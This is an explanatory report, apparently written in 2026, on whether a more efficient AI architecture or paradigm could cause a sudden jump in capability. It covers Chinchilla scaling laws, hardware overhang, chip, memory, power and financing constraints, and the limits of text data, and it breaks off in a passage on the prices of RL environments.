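# Whether a more data- and compute-efficient AI architecture could cause a sudden jump in capability

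## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

AI developers build their strongest systems by training very large neural networks on trillions of words of text, in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Some researchers expect a different learning method to achieve the same results with far less text and computation. If one appeared, developers could immediately use it in their existing data centres to train a much stronger system, or run many more copies of it, without buying more chips. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes makes an extreme version of this claim in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system. The opposing view is that better methods arrive as a series of partial improvements, which developers adopt as they come, so capability keeps rising at roughly its earlier rate.

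### Compute, data and method

Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values in the network that training adjusts.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. In RL, the model attempts tasks, mostly ones with checkable answers such as mathematics and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to success. These attempts are also data, but producing them requires running the model, so a shortage of data in RL is largely a shortage of compute.

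An architecture is the design of the neural network. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design from 2017 in which each token draws information from other tokens. A paradigm includes the architecture, the training objective and the source of data. Many predictions about a "new architecture" are actually about a new paradigm. For example, Byrnes expects a learning algorithm modelled on the human cortex.

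### The scaling law

To say how much a method saves, one needs a formula for what the present method costs. The standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted the results to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

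L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 1.97 means that the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 14%. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite training data. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, or six per parameter per token.

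The published constants fit the paper's own data poorly. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early and that rounding β to two decimals had biased the predictions further. Hoffmann's constants imply that the best use of a compute budget is about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods and with the model Hoffmann's team trained. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to another body of text, with the two exponents tied together, and got a third set of constants.

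| Fit | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 521 | 1488 | 0.353 | 0.353 |

Hoffmann's team tested their conclusion by comparing two models trained with roughly the same compute. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.000 and Chinchilla's is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974. Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.031 to the loss, but its extra text reduces it by 0.057. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a large range of tests, although the two models were trained with different optimisers, so the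 split between network size and data does not explain the whole margin.

The best ratio stays near 20 because the exponents α and β are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio changes with compute only to the extent that the two exponents differ. So each time developers double the size of a network, they should double the text as well. A hundredfold larger compute budget calls for about ten times the data, so data could become a limit as budgets grow.

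The formula is less reliable outside the range of its data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widened. The formula also describes one kind of network trained in one way, so a new paradigm would need its own fit.

A better method could lower A or B, which would save the same fraction of parameters or data at every scale, or raise an exponent, which would save a larger fraction as scale increases. For example, two methods could have the same data error at 1 billion tokens, one with the refitted β of 0.3658 and the other with a β of 0.5, the fastest rate that the theory cited by Hoffmann and colleagues allows for this style of training. To reach Chinchilla's data error, the first method would need 1.4 trillion tokens and the second about 200 billion,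 a sevenfold saving that a comparison at 1 billion tokens would not show.

A new paradigm does not necessarily use data or compute more efficiently. Diffusion language models produce text by cleaning up a noisy draft over several passes, while ordinary models write one token after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar scaling exponents for the two. For a given compute budget, it recommends training diffusion models on 2.2 to 6.7 times more data, with a correspondingly smaller network.

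### Saving data and saving compute

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of skill, and more compute-efficient if it needs less compute. For a network of fixed size, the two improve together, because training on half the tokens takes half the computation. But a method that does more computation on each token can need less data without needing less compute.

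| | Needs as much data, or more | Needs less data |
|---|---|---|
| Needs as much compute, or more | Gains in neither: Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter transformer built by scaling up the existing recipe | Gain in data only: a network of about 170 billion parameters that matches Chinchilla on half the text, for 22% more compute |
| Needs less compute | Gain in compute only: Hoffmann's rule for dividing a budget, which reaches a given loss more cheaply but uses more text | Gains in both: training a network of the same size on a smaller set of textbook-quality text |

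Chinchilla outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, even though Megatron-Turing NLG used about 70% more compute than Gopher by the 6ND formula. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that Hoffmann's rule cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. They also list textbook-quality text among the changes that let developers train on much smaller datasets. That example somewhat overstates the learner's own data efficiency, because somebody has to write or select the good text first.

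The data-only case is the most likely to mislead. Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla's loss with less text by training a larger network. With half the text (700 billion tokens), the refitted scaling law implies about 2.4 times the parameters and 1.22 times the compute. With a quarter of the text, the network needs about 15 times the parameters, or roughly a trillion, and 3.7 times the compute. Below about 190 billion tokens, no network is large enough, because the error from limited data alone would push the loss above Chinchilla's. These larger networks lie well outside the range of the fit, so the exact multiples are rough, but the form of the equation implies that the parameters and compute needed both rise as the amount of text falls.

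A new architecture could have the same fault. If it learned from a tenth of the text but used twenty times the compute on each token, total compute would double. That would relieve a shortage of data, but each existing data centre could train only half as many models in the same time. A sudden jump in capability on existing machines therefore requires a gain in compute efficiency, whether or not data efficiency improves.

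Developers now often use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference, which means running a model on users' requests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget, and that well-known models far exceed this ratio because a small network trained for longer takes less compute to run. A method that reduced the compute needed for training but increased the compute needed for inference would shift the chip shortage from training to inference.

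### How to measure a gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to rise to match it. If a new network needs 10^25 FLOP to reach the skill that a transformer reaches with 10^26, the gain is 10. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by such gains, so a data centre that supplies 10^26 FLOP to the new method supplies an effective 10^27. Each gain applies to a stated level of skill because gains can vary with scale. As the example with the two exponents showed, a method can gain nothing at small scale and a great deal at large scale. The reverse can also happen.

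Gains in these units can be compared with the ordinary pace of improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated, from language models published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about 27 months of improvement in methods, or 17 to 47 months across the interval. Growth in physical compute contributed even more to progress over those years, so the same gain equals fewer months of the combined trend. Their data also don't settle whether past methods changed the exponents. The model they chose assumes that each year's methods multiply effective parameters and data by a constant factor, but versions in which the exponents varied did nearly as well on held-out data.

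### Overhang and where the idea came from

An overhang is hardware already built that a better method could use at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea widely known in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The article *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes the situation he had in mind, in which chips keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write. When the software finally works, cheap hardware is plentiful, and copies of the system soon outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* adds the opposite case, in which the software comes first, the hardware to run it is still expensive, and powerful systems stay rare for a while.

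Writers have since used the word for several other things. LessWrong's *Computing overhang* applies it to new algorithms that exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than older ones. This sense is the closest to the claim about architecture. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses it for how much leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wished and were allowed to, especially by training with more compute. In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Zach Stein-Perlman says he asked friends to define the term and got different answers. He advises people to define it every time or stop using it.

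Reducing overhang in one sense can increase it in another. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, recounts and rejects an old argument for building AI quickly. According to that argument, as long as the smartest systems occupy a large part of the world's hardware, no single breakthrough can unleash thousands of them. That holds only while the smartest systems need that much hardware. If a more efficient method arrives later, all the hardware built for the earlier method becomes overhang for the new one.

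Bostrom also offered a formula for the speed of the change. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes it as

dI/dt = O/R

where I is a system's intelligence, O is "optimization power", the effort going into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. A new architecture enters through R. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought that recalcitrance could be very low if a single last insight were missing when much else was ready. Growth can also speed up through O, once the system does part of the work on itself. If O rises in proportion to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall's objection is that R may rise with I too, as the easy improvements run out; if both rise linearly, growth settles down to a steady rate and nothing explodes. He also points out that Bostrom gave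 none of the three quantities a unit. The formula sorts the arguments, then, and cannot predict a date or a size.

Commenters on the reading guide objected to overhang more directly. If plentiful hardware helps, they asked, why would developers not already have been using it on the way to a human-level system? One commenter replied that the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that it fails completely until it suddenly works. But the commenter conceded that the overhang would then no longer explain the jump, and that one would have to explain why the algorithm works all at once.

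### What "sudden" means

A model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, can jump while its loss barely changes. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.026 below Gopher's, but it scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. A jump on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a new method.

The capability of a single developer's AI systems can jump before anyone outside knows about it, for instance when the first full-sized training run with a new method finishes. The useful threshold for a sudden jump here is several years of progress, at the earlier rate, within months. Bostrom's takeoff categories instead measure the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A jump in one developer's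 systems could come well before AI reaches human level.

A trained model affects the world at large only when someone runs many copies of it and firms, governments or criminals put them to use. The overhang in inference hardware matters most at this stage, because the owner of the first powerful system could run many copies as soon as it had the machines. A jump in capability inside one laboratory could still take years to show in the economy if the chips were in use for other work or customers were slow to adopt the system.

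The first step in judging the claim is to identify what limits AI now (chips, memory, power, money and data), because easing a constraint that isn't holding AI back would change little. The gap between models and people then suggests how much data and compute could be saved, and earlier architectures show how much of that saving researchers have achieved in one step. Any newly claimed gain has to be tested to check that it doesn't come from an unfair comparison or fade with scale. If it passes, the next questions are how much and how quickly the method could improve AI on existing hardware, and whether a small group or AI systems themselves might find it. How likely a sudden jump is, and how much that should change forecasts of advanced AI, depends on all of these answers.

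## Finding which physical limit holds AI progress back

A limit binds if relaxing it would speed up progress. High prices alone don't prove that a limit binds. A developer with 100,000 idle chips and no electricity to run them would gain nothing from another 100,000 chips, however expensive they were. To judge whether a limit binds, one needs to know how much of the input exists, how fast the supply is growing and how long new supply takes to arrive (the lead time). Rising prices and idle stock also help identify the limit, because buyers bid up the price of whatever is scarce while the inputs used with it pile up.

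The sudden-jump claim depends on compute being the thing that is short.

### How much compute exists

The research institute Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million were running, depending on whether a chip takes one quarter or two to go from sale to operation.

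The stock tripled during 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If that rate held through 2026, makers would add about 33 million H100-equivalents this year and total sales would pass 50 million. This is an extrapolation, but sales of at least one kind of chip have kept up. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

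The leading developers, including the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, probably use less than half of this stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together, these three had 20 to 30% of the operating total. The hardware that the leading developers don't use runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and models for images, biology and robotics. A developer with a much better method could therefore try to rent a lot of extra hardware.

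The market for renting AI chips is tight. The hourly price of renting one rose about 30% in the early months of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), summarizing work by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, reports that the supply of tokens is growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and demand by a factor of about 10. The comparison is rough, but together with rising prices it is fairly good evidence that compute is holding AI progress back.

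### What developers use it for

A developer divides its compute among final training runs, research experiments and serving users. The final run produces the model it releases. Experiments include running smaller-scale trials, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released.

Final training runs take a surprisingly small share of developers' R&D compute spending. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

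| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Second half of 2024 and first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending. The final run's share of computation is probably higher, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting. The estimates are also quite uncertain. For example, leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%.

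According to Epoch's breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, the company spent about $5 billion on R&D and $2 billion on serving users. Final training runs took about 7% of the total, experiments 64% and serving users 29%. A method that made only final runs ten times cheaper would free about 6% of the developer's compute budget. If it also made experiments ten times cheaper, it would free 64%, and if it made the model ten times cheaper to run as well, it would free 90%. The developer could instead spend as much as before on the final run and get ten times the effective compute from it. Either way, the effect on research speed and on the number of copies in use depends mostly on how much the method lowers the cost of experiments and of running the model.

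### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's data and feed it to the logic at high speed. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the logic dies and mounts them beside the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

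The bottleneck in this chain has moved from packaging to memory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. By the industry estimates Epoch AI uses, TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. As packaging became easier to get, memory ran short. All three memory makers are effectively sold out, and the shortage is expected to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them.

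Memory limits AI chip production more than logic does. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. These companies can get more logic by outbidding the makers of phone and PC chips, but they have almost nobody left to outbid for memory, so getting more of it requires new factories. Memory also rose from 52% of the four companies' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

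Logic chips may not stay easy to get, because Nvidia's next generation moves to a newer manufacturing process and AI will take up a larger share of the most advanced production lines.

A new architecture could halve the number of operations and still need as much memory as before, if it kept a large store of information next to the processor or moved data more often. On chips limited by the memory shortage, it would gain less than the drop in operations suggests.

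### Power and grid connections

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), compared with 946 MW for xAI's Colossus 2 and 824 MW for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch expects its data centre estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Cooling adds 20 to 40% to the power draw at peak.

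Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that developers have taken some of the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. Computing capacity per site has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Together, these rates imply that a megawatt supports roughly 40% more computing each year.

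If power were the main constraint on AI progress, finished chips should be sitting in warehouses waiting for electricity. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning revenue about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it said this happened "within weeks". This is only one company, but its experience suggests that power was not the main constraint at the time. A utility can still delay a particular site for years, and developers have to build where they can get a connection.

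Power could well be the next limit. The biggest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the largest site's power capacity kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's present size, it would be about 3,600 MW by then. Someone could still start a larger site in time, but present plans fall behind the trend.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the AI chips in Epoch's sales count would draw over 10 gigawatts (GW). Including servers and buildings roughly doubles that. New Carlisle cost around $35 billion for 1.1 GW. At that price, $1 trillion would buy about 30 GW, more than all those chips could draw.

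### Money

Spending is already close to that level. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The four biggest spenders (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) invested $413 billion in 2025, 84% more than in 2024. In May, Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600 to $700 billion for 2026.

Spending by individual developers has grown even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

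Money doesn't seem to be the limit yet. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch's Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Memory makers' factories are also sold out, which suggests that buyers still have cash. But if Epoch's trend held, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to fund further growth in spending from reserves, lenders or shareholders.

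A second limit, a few years away, is the growth of the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The world's stock of chips roughly triples each year. The leading developers have been able to grow faster than the industry because they started with a small share of it. If the top two have 20% today and quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its own, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the industry. Continuing to quadruple their compute would require capital spending to more than double every year, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

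### What a one-gigawatt site could train

The calculation below estimates how large a model a developer could train on existing hardware. It uses a figure of 900,000 H100-equivalents per GW. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so it needs about 1,400 watts in all, and 1 GW would run about 710,000 of them. Newer chips do more computation per watt. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 900,000 per GW.

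At 16-bit precision, an H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Real training runs reach only part of the peak speed, which Epoch AI assumes is 15 to 35% for pre-training and less for RL. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds.

| | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per H100-equivalent | 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second | 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second |
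| Whole site over 100 days, at peak | 7.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 15.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| At 15% of peak | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| At 25% of peak | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| At 35% of peak | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP |

The largest training run in Epoch's public estimates is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Based on the 25% row, a 1 GW site could do about four to eight times as much computation in 100 days.

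The run would also be affordable. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range Epoch uses for 2025, it would cost $3.2 to $6.5 billion. That is 6 to 13% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. Its final runs in 2024 accounted for about 7% of that year's compute spending.

No one has announced a run of this size, though a developer may have done one without announcing it, since Epoch has little data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025. A likely reason not to do one is that the whole site would be unable to serve users or run experiments for 100 days. Data is also a limit, because a run of 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 110 trillion tokens.

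### How a 2024 forecast has held up

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assessed whether it was technically feasible for training runs to keep growing fourfold each year until 2030. It examined power, chip manufacturing, data and latency, which is the delay from steps that must happen one after another however many chips a developer owns. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030.

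That is 400 times the figure for Grok 4. If that figure grew fourfold each year from July 2025, developers would reach the forecast level in late 2029, so the forecast was on course at the last public data point.

The hardware trend allows a second check. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 25% utilization, as above, a 100-day run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 47 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had 80,000 in August 2024. Doubling that every seven months gives about 700,000 by mid-2026, which matches Epoch's estimate for New Carlisle, and 47 million in early 2030.

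Both checks support the study only if the trends continue. With today's chips and building costs, 47 million H100-equivalents would need about 52 GW of power and cost about $1.7 trillion. Better chips will reduce both numbers, but the difficulty of funding this growth is much clearer now than it was in 2024. The study estimated what was technically possible, and in its own 2026 analysis Epoch doubts that anyone can keep paying for this growth without dramatic economic change.

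An earlier hardware survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the computing power of leading systems grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year from more chips and another 1.6 from better ones. Their hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year, and their power needs doubled each year. If budgets and power stopped growing, better chips would still increase compute by a factor of roughly 1.6 a year.

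### Why training compute isn't the whole story

A better model does not always need a larger training run. The standard example is OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch's researchers estimated in September 2025 that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. Developers had found that they could improve results more cheaply by applying reinforcement learning to a smaller model and using more computation when it answers than by doing a larger pre-training run.

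The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this route is running out too. He compared two charts of scores on a mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Using 100 times more compute to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL was about half as steep, so matching a given gain from compute used to answer takes about twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute. Data from o3, the next model, fit the pattern, with 10,000 times more RL compute raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

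Ord then compares how much more compute it takes to improve by one model generation. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Other researchers estimate that the same gain would take roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. By the half-slope rule, it would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because developers started from almost nothing. If RL goes from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pre-training, the total rises by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. According to Ord, the remaining option is to let models think for longer, which takes extra compute for every answer.

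The million is the least reliable number in this argument. It is the product of several uncertain conversions, and the slopes come from competition scores, which can't go above 100%. Most of them are from one company's charts, which have no numbers on the compute axis. It is more certain that a tenfold increase costs far more once RL is a large part of the budget.

The conclusion about inference is easier to dispute. Ord treats the cost of longer answers as one that developers can't spread, but that cost is falling fast. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, after about a year and a half, answers 30 times longer would cost what the short ones cost now. Epoch AI also reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, while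 computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so developers are getting more out of each chip.

Ord's slopes also describe one way of doing RL. He points out that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction. Someone who expects a better learning method can read that as a measure of how much there is to gain. The gap suggests where greater efficiency would help most, though it doesn't show that a better method exists.

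### What a more efficient method would relieve

Getting more compute requires memory, power and money, and each takes time to obtain. New memory production may not end the shortage before 2028, and a large site takes up to two years to build. A method that needed less compute would avoid that wait if it ran well on the chips already in use.

Developers would run short again. Demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, so they would probably use the savings for larger models, more experiments and more users.

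| Limit | What a more compute-efficient method would relieve | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Logic chips and packaging | Existing chips would do more useful training, and more serving if the method is also cheaper to run | The pace at which factories add chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | The shortage would ease if the method also stores and moves less data | The whole shortage, if it needs the same memory for fewer operations |
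| Power and grid connections | Each megawatt would support more training or more users | The wait for a new site or connection |
| Money | A model of given skill would cost less to train | The cost of the next expansion, and the debts from the last one |
| Training data | Nothing, unless the method is also more sample-efficient | The need for more text or other data as models grow |
| Latency | Some of the delay, if the method needs fewer steps in sequence | Any steps that must still happen one after another |

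## Finding how far data holds AI progress back

Even a developer that had collected the 110 trillion tokens for a 100-day run at a one-gigawatt site could still be short of data, because the text may not teach what the developer wants the model to learn. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, separates three kinds of shortage:

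- **Quantity:** the developer needs more data of a kind it already has, such as more encyclopaedia articles or more programming exercises of the same difficulty.
- **Quality:** the developer has data on a skill, but the examples are too weak. It might have a million amateur answers to hard mathematics problems and few careful solutions by experts.
- **Coverage:** the skill is missing from the data. Finished financial models in Excel are easy to find, for example, but recordings of an analyst building one are rare.

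Forethought judges, without giving a measurement, that limits on the quantity and quality of data already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs. Progress still continued at the same pace in 2025 because developers had turned to reinforcement learning.

### Quantity: how much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much public text people have written and when developers would use it up. The 2024 revision starts from Google's index, about 250 billion pages averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

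The team judged that 10 to 40% of this text is good enough to train on once developers remove duplicates, and that training on it several times can be as useful as having up to five times as much. That gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. In the median projection, developers use the whole stock in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. If they train smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to run, they run out about a year sooner.

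*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that an earlier version of this forecast had high-quality English text running out by 2024. Progress didn't stop that year. One likely reason is that "high-quality" was too narrow a category, since experiments have shown that well-filtered web pages can train a better model than hand-picked collections.

The revised forecast is on course so far. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*, from October 2026, puts the largest training sets at tens of trillions of tokens, and the 2.4-fold trend gives 58 trillion for 2026. Developers publish little about their data, so this is a loose check. Training compute can be used as a second check, since training on the whole stock at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the estimate for Grok 4. If the largest run kept growing fourfold a year from July 2025, it would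 reach that level in late 2028. The date would be later if RL took a growing share of the compute, because RL doesn't use up web text. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch thought feasible by 2030, would need about 820 trillion tokens, twice the effective stock.

Other sources of text each have problems. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and the text is private and split among rival companies. Paying people to write is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Models write much more cheaply, and OpenAI's reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But repeatedly training models on model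 output tends to make their text increasingly uniform and unrealistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, and training on model output works best where a computer can check the output, as in mathematics and programming.

### What repeated text is worth

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports results from more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, trained on up to 900 billion tokens. The runs varied in how much text was repeated, with up to 1,500 passes (epochs) over the same data. In one comparison, a model of 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion different tokens.

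They fitted the results to

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The fitted constant R* is about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Average value of a token, compared with fresh text |
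|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 × U | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 × U | 37% |
| Unlimited | 16 × U | Approaches zero |

So training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much new text, but beyond about 16 passes, each further pass uses just as much compute and adds very little. The estimate of 400 trillion tokens of effective stock already includes a fivefold allowance for repetition, so multiplying it by 16 would count repetition twice. In the same experiments, mixing Python code into the training text roughly doubled the effective number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language. These experiments used models far smaller than today's best, so applying the results to tens of trillions of tokens is an extrapolation.

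Text will therefore probably become a serious limit on pre-training towards the end of the decade.

### Quality: expert examples and practice tasks

Developers first raised data quality by filtering. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model did best when trained on the top 10% of a raw web crawl, and repeating that 10% was as good as adding the rest. But filtering can only select from what people have already published, so developers now pay experts to produce more data.

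bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes the work. Coders, lawyers, bankers and other professionals receive small self-contained tasks on an online platform, in which they write a prompt, grade a model's answer, correct it or produce a better one. One contractor said that the client sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for work that ran over, which can't have helped the quality. Forethought mentions a reported OpenAI project that paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

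The other main product is the RL environment, a simulated workplace in which a model can practise. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*. An environment defines what the model can do, such as run code or click buttons, and what happens when it does. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In a copy of Excel, the instruction might be to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a reference answer. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, but a programming environment often supports only one.

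| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | Around $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

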